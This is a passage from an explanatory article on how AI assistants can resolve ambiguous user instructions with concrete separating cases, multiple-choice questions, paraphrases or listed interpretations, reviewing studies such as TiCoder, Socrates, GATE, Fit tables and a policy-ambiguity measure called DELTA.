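The abstract reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, but the results for the seven individual models average about 34 points, even when the simulated user supplies the outputs. Fakhoury and colleagues call these gains an upper bound, because real users sometimes answer wrongly. An output from the user gives more information than a yes or no, but this advantage shrinks or disappears if people often get the output wrong.

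*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, gives another reason to prefer having users accept or reject tests. Some tests check a condition, such as whether a sorted list contains the same items as the original, instead of a single value. Users can judge such a condition more easily than they can write one.

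### Choosing from a list of outcomes

The tool that Barnaby and colleagues built for questions like the one about Alice's imaginary photo is called Socrates. It builds each question in five steps:

1. For each pair of candidate programs, work out the conditions under which their outputs differ.
2. Combine some of these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each extra detail.
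3. Work out what every program does in that situation, and sort the programs into at most four groups of roughly equal size.
4. For each group, find a short description that is true of its outputs and false of the others.
5. Use a language model to turn the situation and the descriptions into plain English.

In one example, three programs each add a column to a table, containing the sum of the first two columns. One program first removes rows that start with a negative number, another removes rows that start with zero, and the third removes nothing. Socrates describes a table with two rows, one starting with −1 and the other with 0. It then asks whether the result should have both rows, only the row starting with 0, or only the row starting with −1, which the user can answer without calculating any sums.

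Socrates needed about twice as many questions when the researchers had it use any condition that separated two programs instead of searching for a good situation.

Eighteen computer science students answered questions from Socrates and from older tools that asked them to give the output for a concrete input. Each student worked in three of four areas, and the researchers told them what each program was supposed to do.

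| | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, supplied output | Time, multiple choice | Time, supplied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 s | 98.8 s |
| JSON (nested data) | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 s | 70.5 s |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 s | 38.6 s |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 s | 21.2 s |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 s | 55.9 s |

The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was significant only for tables, where supplying an output meant typing out a table.

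In *Choose, Don't Label*, Socrates also asks about separating cases, since it describes a situation in which the programs disagree. The main difference is that the student recognises the right output instead of producing it. This could explain the result, and the mistakes that Barnaby and colleagues describe fit. One student wrote 2 instead of 3 when counting messages, and another left out a record that should have appeared with an empty value. In a crowded photo, students had to find a bicycle that was out of focus and partly hidden. These students may have understood the rule and slipped while applying it. The paper's result therefore counts against making users work out outputs more than against showing them cases.

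Supplied outputs do have the advantage of letting the assistant see what went wrong. Barnaby and colleagues could not work out why students had picked wrong options, because a wrong choice does not show the reasoning behind it.

An older study compared picking an outcome with picking a rule. Mayer and colleagues had 29 people extract data from three documents using different versions of FlashProg. In one version, people answered questions about which piece of text to highlight. In another, they saw the current rule in English with alternatives for each part. A basic version had neither feature. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version. They also seemed to make fewer errors with the rules, but the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.06). There was no significant difference between questions and rules.

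Users much preferred the questions to the rules. When each feature was available, 27 of the 29 used the questions but only 13 used the rules. They rated the questions 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness and the rules 4.2. However, users could see an uncertainty from FlashProg's questions, whereas with the rules they had to find the faulty part themselves. The rules were also hard to read, with phrases like "first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". The three rules for the mailbox are much easier to understand, so the study provides little evidence on whether a user would rather choose among those or among outcomes.

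### When the answer is wrong

Suppose the user answers that Ana's email should go to the archive. If the assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, it eliminates A and C and becomes certain of B. If it assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

P(B | "archive") = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

| | Before the question | After "archive", no errors | After "archive", 10% errors |
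|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Reading B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Reading C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |

The difference matters if the user meant A but misread the question. Under strict elimination, the assistant rules out A permanently and archives new messages from clients with complete confidence. The more cautious calculation still treats A as possible.

Under the earlier loss table, acting on B after this answer has an expected loss of about 2.1, because a 21% chance remains of a mistake with a loss of 10. A second question about another client in Ana's position would reduce the expected loss to about 1.1, so it is worth asking if the interruption adds a loss of less than 1. If the user chooses the archive again, the probability of B rises to 0.97. If the user says "keep" this time, the two answers cancel out and the probabilities return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

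This assumes the two mistakes are independent. Someone who reads "you last wrote to her" as "she last wrote to you" may make the same mistake twice, so the assistant should change the wording as well as the client.

The error rate to assume for a user's answer depends on the format of the question. In the study by Barnaby and colleagues, about 36% of the supplied outputs were wrong. If answers about Ana were wrong that often, "archive" would raise the probability of B only from 0.30 to 0.43. A question about one email is much easier than finding a bicycle in a crowded photo, but an assistant that asks a user to sort out a long thread should trust the answer less.

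Mistakes also accumulate over several questions. Socrates needed between four and six questions per task on average. If users answer 88.5% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will get four in a row right only 61% of the time. If they answer 64.1% correctly, that falls to 17%. Socrates removes every program that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake removes the right one. With a simulated user who never made mistakes, it found the right program in all 157 test tasks, but the researchers had made sure that the right program was always among the candidates.

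TiCoder has the same weakness. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that one wrong answer about a test removes every correct program, so a participant who made that mistake could succeed only by saying that none of the remaining programs was right. PICK provides some protection by dropping a candidate only after two answers contradict it, but this requires extra questions.

Sometimes the user is right and the assistant has misunderstood the case. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) deals with programs that rely on image recognition, which may leave a digit's value uncertain. Its method works out the set of outputs each program might give and removes a program only if the user's answer is outside that set. The method can also ask the user what the digit is. An assistant that isn't sure whether an email signed "B." came from Ben could do the same, so that it doesn't reject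 a reading because it was wrong about the sender.

### Answers that fit none of the options

A user who has to choose between "archive" and "keep" may want neither, or may not know which they want. If the question allows no other answer, the user will probably guess, and the assistant will treat the guess as evidence. Fakhoury and colleagues call it "imperative" to offer an option to skip for this reason.

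Several different answers can fall outside the expected ones, and the assistant should handle them differently.

| Answer | What it may mean | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Neither" | The outcome the user wants is not on the list | Ask what should happen and look for a missing reading |
| "It depends" | The case leaves out a fact that matters | Ask which fact, then show the case with and without it |
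| "Skip" | The user is unsure or doesn't want to decide | Leave the probabilities unchanged and try an easier case |
| "That can't happen" | The case is unrealistic | Leave the probabilities unchanged and pick another case |

For example, the user might say, "It depends whether Ana asked me something." None of the three readings depends on whether an email contains a question, so the assistant learns that it missed one. It can then describe two emails from Ana, one with a question and one without, and ask about each.

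Lahiri and colleagues included a third answer, "undefined", for tests that have no right result. Their examples include a test for the square root of −4 and one that passes only if today is Sunday. An "undefined" answer removes no programs.

TiCoder can ask such questions because its scoring ignores programs that crash. In one task, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gave a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The reference program crashed too, so the ideal user answered "undefined", which gave TiCoder no information. Counting crashes as a separate outcome would have shown that most of the programs could not handle the input, a sign that the case might not be valid.

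The extra options also need clear wording. FlashProg showed the "nothing" option as the text with crosses through it, which some users found confusing at first.

### From one answer to a rule

When the user says that Ana's email should go to the archive, the answer fits reading B, but it also fits "archive anything from Ana". The assistant still has to decide what to do with everyone else's email. To find out which rule the user meant, it can ask about another client or restate the rule: "So I'll archive all mail from any client you haven't written to for 30 days, including messages that arrived today. Is that right?"

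The restatement lets the user correct the assistant's generalisation, and the phrase about today's messages reminds them of its least obvious consequence. The restatement could also include the number of emails involved, since a user who expects to lose a few old emails would probably object on hearing that the rule covers 400. FlashProg similarly shows, beside each alternative rule, how many pieces of text it would add or remove.

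People can approve a restated rule without noticing what it leaves out. Lahiri describes a formal rule for finding the elements two lists share. The rule required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements.

To catch such gaps, Lahiri recommends checking that a rule accepts the correct output for each known example and rejects altered versions of it. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The faulty rule accepts this, but it also accepts [2], so it fails the second check. An assistant can use the user's answers in the same way. If the user said to archive Ana's email, the restated rule should require that outcome, not merely permit it. Lahiri considers validating such rules one of the most important open problems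 in the field, since only the user knows what the rule is supposed to mean.

Checking the final result against the user's answer is also safer than just adding the answer to the model's instructions. Fakhoury and colleagues found that including one correct test in the request raised GPT-4-32k's accuracy on HumanEval from 60.7% to 65.3%, and including all the available tests raised it to 70.4%. TiCoder, which runs the candidate programs on the test and removes those that conflict with the answer, reached 76.1% after one accept-or-reject question. The comparison is not quite fair, because TiCoder could choose among 100 programs and had picked an especially informative test. But it shows that a model can be given the right answer to several cases and still write a program that gets the task wrong.

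The assistant can keep the confirmed cases and reuse them. TiCoder returns the code together with the tests the user accepted, so a programmer can rerun them after later changes. Suppose that a month later the email user adds, "But keep anything about invoices." The assistant can apply the revised rule to Ana's and Ben's emails, neither of which mentions an invoice. If either outcome changes, the assistant has probably misunderstood the addition and should ask before it acts.

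Saved cases can be wrong or out of date, because users sometimes answer mistakenly or change their minds. A mistaken answer would make the assistant reject the correct rule every time it ran the test. If a new instruction conflicts with a saved case, the assistant should show the user both and ask which one holds.

### How the question can steer the answer

A proposed outcome may help the user, as it seems to have done with the list [1, 2, 4, 6], but it may also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if TiCoder had proposed the wrong output, 3, participants might not have noticed. Every participant rejected a test that wrongly accepted "Hello_world" as two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, but the capital letter made that mistake easy to spot. The study included no test with a wrong output as tempting as 3.

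If users tend to agree with proposals, a yes is weaker evidence than a no. Suppose the assistant proposes to archive Ana's email. Users who want this say yes 98% of the time, but 30% of those who don't want it also say yes, because they aren't paying attention. A yes then raises the probability of reading B from 0.30 to only 0.58, while a no lowers it to 0.01. Asking "archive or keep?" avoids favouring either outcome and takes the user no more effort. For a long or complicated output, a proposal may still be worth the risk of a careless yes, because the user would find it hard to produce the output themselves.

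The details of the case can also affect the answer. Nearly any user will want to keep Ana's email if it is an urgent complaint, but many will be willing to archive it if it is a seasonal greeting. Both versions separate reading B from A and C equally well, but the user may respond to the email's content instead of the dates. To avoid this, the assistant can leave out details that none of the readings depend on, or show both versions. If the user answers the two versions differently, the content matters and the assistant needs a new reading.

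Even a plain case can favour one reading over another. Reading B looks careless when it removes a message that arrived yesterday. Reading A looks bad when it keeps every automatic notice sent daily by a client the user stopped dealing with months ago. A user who sees only one of these cases may reject whichever reading it makes look bad. When the stakes justify another question, the assistant should show two cases, one awkward for each reading.

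### How current assistants ask

Several coding assistants have a built-in tool for asking questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and can let the user select more than one option. The application displaying the questions can add an "Other" option with a text field, and it can let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply. Developers can also turn on previews, which show a picture of each option when a visual comparison would help, as with page layouts.

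When Claude asks for permission, it presents a specific action, such as deleting a file, and the application can let the user approve it, change it, reject it or suggest an alternative. This resembles accepting or rejecting a proposed outcome, but the action is the one Claude is about to take, not one chosen to show where two readings diverge.

Other tools are similar. Gemini CLI's *Ask User Tool* supports one to four questions, which can be multiple choice, free text or yes/no. Rao's *Feat* introduced a tool for OpenAI's Codex that takes one to three questions and advises the model to ask only one unless several independent decisions are blocking its work. In January 2026, Cunningham's *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX* added "Other/None" answers, improved the handling of notes, and made Codex ask for confirmation if the user leaves a question unanswered. LangChain's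 *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* always includes "Other" in multiple-choice questions, and users must answer every question unless the model marks it as optional.

These tools determine only the format of a question, not its content. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, and Claude might ask about target platforms and backend preferences. Those questions are about general choices rather than cases, but a separating case would fit the same format. The question that shows Ana's and Ben's emails together has exactly four possible outcomes, which fill the list, and the user can choose "Other" to answer "it depends" or "I don't know".

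The assistant also has to be ready to get no answer. A reply in *Cursor python sdk use*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, explains that when the agent runs locally through Cursor's programming kit, the software hides its clarifying questions and declines them automatically. An automatic decline is not evidence of what the user wants, so the assistant should not take it as approval of its best guess. It can archive the emails on which all the readings agree, leave Ana's and Ben's in place, and list them in its report.

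## How concrete cases compare with plain questions, paraphrases and guessing

A tool for asking questions can present a case where two readings diverge, a list of paraphrases or an open question, so developers need to know which helps users most. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran the closest early comparison in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions the user in ordinary language, then uses the conversation to predict what the user would want in new situations.

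### The GATE experiment

Li and colleagues gave each of 388 people one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. People's views on these vary, so GPT-4 had to learn what each participant thought. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes:

- Edge cases: GPT-4 invented a concrete example and asked for a verdict, such as whether the participant would read a certain article about fusion cuisine.
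- Yes-or-no questions: GPT-4 asked about a general preference, such as whether the participant enjoyed articles on health and wellness.
- Open questions: GPT-4 asked, for example, which hobbies the participant had and what made them appealing.
- Written prompt: the participant described their preferences in a paragraph, and GPT-4 asked nothing.

For the articles, two more groups labelled real news stories. One group saw random stories, and the other saw stories from 15 clusters in turn, to cover a wide range.

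All participants then judged a new set of articles, situations or addresses, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. Its score was the probability it had given to the participant's actual answer. For example, if it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues then subtracted the score GPT-4 got by guessing with no information about the participant. They also tracked this gain minute by minute, so a method did better if GPT-4's predictions improved quickly.

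All three kinds of question improved on guessing for all three subjects. The improvement was statistically significant for all three kinds on articles and stealing bread, but only for edge cases on email addresses. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts on every subject, though the study was too small to establish this for stealing bread. Open questions did especially well for articles, where they significantly beat both ways of labelling real stories.

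The email result doesn't show that edge cases work better than the other questions. Only 19 or 20 people used each kind of question for that subject. With samples this small, one method can reach statistical significance while another narrowly misses it, even if they work about equally well.

Open questions probably worked well for articles because there was so much to learn about each person's interests. Suppose a person's interest in each of 30 topics is an independent coin flip, so there are 30 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no verdict on one article gives at most 1 bit, while an open reply that settles six topics gives 6. The archiving instruction has only three readings, and the cases of Ana and Ben are enough to settle which one is right.

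Written prompts did slightly worse than guessing for email addresses. This may be chance, but some participants also described rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". On a scale from 1 to 7, people who wrote prompts about articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Concrete cases made people notice what they had left out, which is one argument for showing a case before the assistant acts.

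Participants generally rated answering questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's minds, since suggestions can shape preferences. For each test item, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had questioned with the share among people who had written prompts, and found no shift. But because they compared averages from different groups of people, they could have missed a change if the questions pushed some people toward "yes" and others toward "no".

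### Why GATE tests separating cases only in part

GATE's edge cases were not necessarily cases where two readings diverge. The prompt told GPT-4 to write the most informative edge case it could and to cover different aspects each time. GPT-4 didn't first list candidate readings, and no program checked that different readings would lead to different answers about the case.

One participant answered no to GPT-4's question about whether to accept "user.name+alias@example.co.uk". At least three rules could explain that answer.

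| Address | No plus signs | No dots before the @ | No endings like .co.uk | Participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| user.name+alias@example.co.uk | reject | reject | reject | "no" |
| user.name@123-example.com | accept | reject | accept | "sure" |

The first address breaks all three rules at once, so it can't distinguish between them. The second, which GPT-4 showed later, rules out the objection to dots but leaves the other two possible. An address such as "user+alias@example.com" would have tested the rule about plus signs alone.

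Another participant learned of the same issue from a yes-or-no question about subdomains and special characters. The participant replied that subdomains and underscores were allowed but plus signs were not. Participants could answer in their own words with every method, so yes-or-no questions sometimes drew much more than a yes or a no. This may be one reason those questions did so well.

The task also differed from checking an instruction. GPT-4 started with a broad subject and tried to learn a whole set of preferences, while an assistant that has found two readings needs to settle only one point. The final test may have favoured the edge cases, though, because it also consisted of concrete examples. GATE shows that questions from a model can improve on a guess and on a user's own description, but it gives less evidence about how a well-chosen case would compare with a well-chosen question.

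### Specification by example

Software developers also use concrete cases to clarify instructions. In *specification by example*, customers and developers agree on examples of what a program should do before anyone writes it. Manning's *Chapter 1. Introduction to specification by example and Gherkin* describes specification by example as a process and Gherkin as a notation for it that non-technical people can read. A Gherkin example states a situation, an event and the expected result. A separating case can be written this way once the user's answer is filled in. For the mailbox, it might read, "Given that Ana wrote yesterday and I last wrote to her 40 days ago, when the archiver runs, then her email stays in the inbox."

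Fit (Framework for Integrated Test) puts the examples in a table. Each row gives inputs and the output the customer expects, and developers can connect the table to their program to run the rows as tests. In *Talking Tests*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2007) examined whether such tables help people understand written requirements, even when nobody runs them.

In one experiment, 15 master's students read six requirements for a library's software and answered one question about each. The requirements contained deliberate ambiguities based on ones from a real project. One group received tables with requirements 1, 3 and 5, and the other with 2, 4 and 6, so every student worked both with and without tables.

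| Requirement | Correct with a table | Correct with text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 27 of 45 (60%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |

The overall difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistical test treated each student's six answers as independent. The tables helped a lot with requirements 1, 3 and 4 but not with requirement 2. Students took an average of 8 minutes 23 seconds per question with a table and 7 minutes 48 seconds without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

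Under Requirement 1, the software calculates a library member's number by adding the day, month and year of birth, then subtracting the number of letters in the member's name. If another member already has that number, it subtracts 1 more. The students had to work out the number for Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. Ricca and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the year is 93 or 1993 and whether the apostrophe counts as a letter.

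The right answer is 1991. With the full year and the apostrophe, the calculation is 5 + 4 + 1993 − 11 = 1991. Without the apostrophe it gives 1992, but an existing member, Filippo Ricca, already has that number, so the software subtracts 1 and also gives 1991. The question therefore distinguishes between the two ways of writing the year, but a student could misunderstand the apostrophe and still get full marks.

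The experiment shows that examples can supply details missing from a written requirement. It doesn't show that they do this better than added written explanation, because the comparison group got none. A sentence such as "use all four digits of the year" might have helped just as much. The students were also interpreting a customer's examples, whereas an assistant that shows a case where two readings diverge asks the customer for the outcome.

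Later experiments mostly agreed with the first. *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements* (2009), by Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, reports two experiments with students in Trento and Turin. Fit tables again improved understanding without requiring significantly more effort. *Are Fit tables really talking?*, by Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues, reports three more. Developers also did more correct work with the tables in these, but the benefit varied a lot with their experience.

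Complicated examples may not help. *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008) used a questionnaire and found that FIT tables seemed useful for traditional software but gave web developers no significant help, apparently mainly because the tables for web systems were too complex. APEL shrank its databases so that people could read them, and an assistant should likewise remove anything from a case that the user doesn't need.

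In *Suitability of FIT User Acceptance Tests for Specifying Functional Requirements*, Melnik, Read and Maurer (2004) examined whether examples could serve as the requirements themselves by giving Fit tests to students at two institutions as a specification. Ricca and colleagues point out that every student had the tests and could run them, so there was no comparison group to show how much the examples helped.

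Customers have more trouble with executable acceptance tests than developers do. Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson (2006), in *Executable Acceptance Tests for Communicating Business Requirements*, found that customers could use the tests to convey and check requirements when working with an IT professional, but that an average customer might find the technique hard to learn. Showing users a case where two readings diverge may avoid some of this difficulty, because the assistant writes the example and the user only has to say what should happen.

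Practitioners disagree about whether to keep the examples as automatic tests. In a note added to *The Art of Agile Development* (2010), Jim Shore recommends against it, because maintaining the tests had become too much work and the value came from discussing the examples together. A reply, *are tools necessary for acceptance testing or are they just evil* (2010), argues that automatic tests stay accurate because developers have to keep them passing, while other documentation soon goes out of date. For a one-time mailbox clean-up, the discussion is enough, but a weekly archiving rule is a good reason to save Ana's case as a test.

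### How people respond to clarifying questions

Much of the evidence on how people react to clarifying questions comes from search engines. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of Bing, which displayed a clarifying question on its results page. The researchers used seven templates for the questions, and users engaged with some much more than others. They measured engagement by clicks, which show that people answered a question but not that their answers improved the results.

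*A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) reports that analyses of search data suggest the questions users find useful tend to be specific, longer, positive in tone and subjective. This mildly supports using separating cases, which are specific by design and usually longer than "What do you mean?" But the pattern comes from web search data, and making a question longer won't necessarily make it more useful.

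A poor clarifying question takes time, and people might also engage less with better questions later in the same session. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* describes this result from a controlled experiment with questions of three quality levels.

An assistant should count this as part of the burden of asking. Under the earlier loss table, the question about Ana's email is worth 3.0. Suppose an unhelpful question about folder names lowers the chance that the user will answer the one about Ana from 90% to 70%. That drop adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, on top of the time the user spent on folder names. If the assistant has only a weak question now and expects to have a better one soon, it may be better to wait.

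A small study from November 2026 suggests that people prefer some questions to none. *CLARA* (2026) presents a system that handles requests such as tidying a desk. It asks what the user means by tidying and how to arrange the objects, then shows a picture of the result for the user to check. Six people tried it and two other systems on three tasks. They rated Gemini 2.0, which didn't ask questions, notably lower both for matching their intention and for overall satisfaction. With only six people, this is a first indication, and the study can't separate the benefit of asking from other differences between the systems. Asking first and then showing a picture still makes sense, since the plain questions narrow down a broad request and the picture gives the user something concrete to correct.

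### Answering every reading at once

For a question of fact, the assistant can avoid an extra exchange by giving an answer for each reading. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares this with asking first. One of its ambiguous questions is "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?" An assistant can ask whether the user means the 2002 film, the book or the musical, or it can give all three answers.

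Lee and colleagues showed 100 ambiguous questions to three annotators each and asked whether they would rather answer a clarifying question first or see a full list of interpretations. The majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases. All three annotators chose it for 23 questions and the list for only 5, none of which had more than three interpretations. Those who preferred the clarifying question said it was concise and easy to use, while those who preferred the list found it clearer and more specific. But they were judging questions from a dataset, and someone who actually wanted the answer might be less patient.

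The number of readings matters because every extra answer takes time to read. Suppose that each answer takes 5 seconds to read, and a clarifying question takes 12 seconds to read and answer. Listing three answers instead of one adds 10 seconds, which is quicker than asking the question, but listing four adds 15, which is slower. If each answer is a page long, fewer can be listed before asking becomes quicker. Even a short list can be awkward on a phone or in speech.

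In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, to give such lists, with up to five interpretations and an answer for each. The model earned a higher reward for covering more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, and a lower one for adding unnecessary answers to a clear question.

One test used database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The small trained model gave every valid answer for 74.1% of the ambiguous requests. GPT-5.4, which the researchers only prompted, did so for 16.0% at its highest reasoning effort. The small model had the advantage of training on similar requests, and its figure fell to 49.1% on a different collection of databases. Still, the comparison suggests that prompting a capable model to list every reading won't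 reliably make it do so.

The researchers also tried open clarifying questions. The model first listed the interpretations, then wrote a question to distinguish them. A larger model simulated users by supplying their possible replies, and the first model answered each one. This method covered every valid answer for 63.4% of the ambiguous database requests, compared with 74.1% for the direct list. For questions about a passage of text, the figures were 55.3% and 61.0%. Some clarifying questions addressed the wrong ambiguity, and the simulated users sometimes left out a plausible reply.

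These results don't show that people are better off with a list. Neither model was trained to ask questions, and the researchers measured how many valid answers each method produced, not how quickly a person could find the one they wanted. They leave open which format users prefer.

The experiment did reveal a case where a list helps because the user can't answer a clarifying question. A passage about the history of Silesia mentions several states that ruled it. Someone who asks "What other state ruled it?" may not know enough to say which century they mean, especially if they haven't seen the passage. A list of rulers with dates lets them choose.

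A list can also create ambiguity where there was none. When the questions about a passage were clear, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers matched the correct one, and the rest were wrong or answered a question nobody had asked. Even in good lists, about one label in ten might lead a user to the wrong answer, since human judges found that about 90% of the interpretations fitted their answers.

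Listing every answer stops working when there are too many. In AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, about 7% have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. As with archiving, the approach also fails when the assistant has to act. If the request were "*Delete* horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the assistant couldn't carry out both readings, because one covers every horror film and the other covers only those with a $20 million budget. It should instead ask whether to delete a horror film with a $5 million budget.

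The assistant may also not learn from the list which answer was right, because a user who finds it among three often reads it and moves on without saying which one it was. This is fine for a single question. But if the user sends a similar request every week, the assistant will have to give three answers each time, when one clarifying question could have settled which kind the user wanted.

### The missing comparison

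No published experiment seems to have given the same people the same unclear instructions and compared cases where the readings diverge with paraphrases or plain questions. The FlashProg study came closest, since the same people tried both questions about cases and rules in English, but they began with highlighted examples instead of an instruction. The experiments on TiCoder, Socrates and PICK didn't compare cases with plain questions either.

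Recent user studies make other comparisons. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compares conversations with and without clarifying questions. Participants mark the parts of a reply that they want changed, and later report whether they had noticed each violation of their instructions. That measure would be useful for studying separating cases, whose main purpose is to expose a mistake that the user would otherwise miss. In *ProCompNav* (2026), the same people answer a robot's questions by pressing a button and by typing, then choose the method they prefer. The study also compares asking several questions in a row after a long wait with spreading them over time. An experiment on separating cases could use the same design.

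### When to use each method

Until someone compares these methods directly, the choice between them has to rest on indirect evidence and on what each requires of the user, so the conditions below are a reasonable starting point, not established rules.

| Condition | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| One reading is much more likely and a mistake is easy to notice and undo | Act on it and state the assumption |
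| There are two or three readings with short answers, and giving them all changes nothing | Answer every reading |
| The readings differ in a way that a few plain words can express | Offer paraphrases |
| The descriptions sound alike, or one has a consequence that the user may not foresee | Show a separating case |
| The assistant knows little about what the user wants, or suspects a missing reading | Ask an open question |

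For example, "Does the budget apply to both genres?" is short, and most people will understand what follows from each answer. A paraphrase should work well there. "Clients you haven't written to" is just as short but doesn't make clear what happens to Ana's message, so the assistant should show her case. If the user is choosing a film and hasn't mentioned any genre, asking about one horror film would be a slow start.

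Which format works better also depends on what the user knows. An accountant may find "Should I use the invoice date or the payment date?" easier to answer than a story about a customer who ordered in December and paid in January. Someone who has never kept accounts may find the story easier, as long as they can say which year the sale should go in. If they can't, neither format will produce a useful answer, and the assistant should explain the difference or suggest someone who can decide.

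An assistant can also change method as it learns more. If the user says "Set up rules for my inbox", it can first ask an open question such as "What bothers you most about your inbox now?" If the user replies that old client emails pile up, the assistant can draft the archiving rule, look for readings that treat some emails differently, and show the user Ana's case before it moves anything.

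## Checking policies, laws and other standing rules

A *standing rule*, such as a policy, a law or a system prompt, governs many future situations and usually concerns many people. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of a classroom rule that "students cannot use AI for their homework". It's unclear whether a student may use AI to quiz herself on the course, check her spelling, translate a source or suggest an outline for an essay. If these four questions are independent, the rule has 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, and settling whether she may quiz herself still leaves eight. An assistant helping to write the rule therefore needs to show several cases.

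It also has more than one person to ask. The email user had a single intention, so an unexpected answer was probably a slip. Suppose an assistant reasons the same way about ten teachers, six of whom say the quiz is allowed and four of whom say it isn't. If it starts with two equally likely readings and assumes that 10% of answers are mistakes, the odds that the quiz is allowed become

(0.9 / 0.1)⁶⁻⁴ = 81 to 1.

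The assistant would be 99% sure what the rule means, even though the teachers are almost evenly split. When it asks several people, it should report any split instead of treating the minority's answers as errors.

The people who write a rule may also want to leave part of it open. General wording lets a law cover technologies that nobody foresaw, and it gives judges and agencies room to treat different situations differently. But it can also leave citizens unsure what they must do and let officials enforce the law selectively. Under the "void for vagueness" doctrine, US courts can strike down criminal laws that are not specific enough. Seeing cases where two readings diverge can help a rule's writers find where it is open and decide whether to leave it that way.

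### Measuring how much people disagree

DELTA, a method proposed by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, measures a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. In the automatic version, GPT-5 receives two policies on the same subject and tries to write cases that comply with one and violate the other. For instance, a student who writes her own essay and has AI check the spelling complies with "Students must write their own homework" but may violate "Students cannot use AI for their homework". The case also tests each policy for ambiguity, because readers may disagree about whether spelling checks count as using AI "for" homework.

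Each rater then answers two questions: does the policy permit this case, and does it prohibit it? A rater who says that it permits the case and doesn't prohibit it gets a value of 1, and one who says the opposite gets 0. A rater who says that the policy does neither gets 0.5. If *x* is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

4*x*(1 − *x*).

A case's score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average answer is exactly one half. The policy's score is the average of its case scores. Suppose ten teachers judge the student who quizzes herself.

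| Teachers | Permitted? | Prohibited? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | 0 |
| 2 | no | no | 0.5 |

The average is (6 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.7, so the score is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. Of this, 0.20 comes from the two teachers who couldn't place the case and 0.64 from differences between the teachers.

The two parts are worth keeping separate because ten undecided teachers would produce the same score of 1 as five who are sure the quiz is allowed and five who are sure it isn't. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues cite work by Chen and Zhang, who found that people's own uncertainty fell when they received more context, while disagreement between people fell when they discussed the case. Applying one remedy to both problems tended to reduce one and increase the other.

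To compare the automatic version with human judgment, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on speech. Some were precise, such as a ban on incitement based on a legal test, and others were as loose as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." They also collected 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers told them to ignore their own views and apply the policy like a referee. Language models playing stakeholders with different viewpoints judged the same cases.

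The two rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is a moderate result from one subject and 20 policies, so simulated raters can suggest which policies to examine but can't replace the people concerned. Still, asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much worse, even when the prompt told it to imagine cases and people who might disagree about them.

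### Rules that sound clearer than they are

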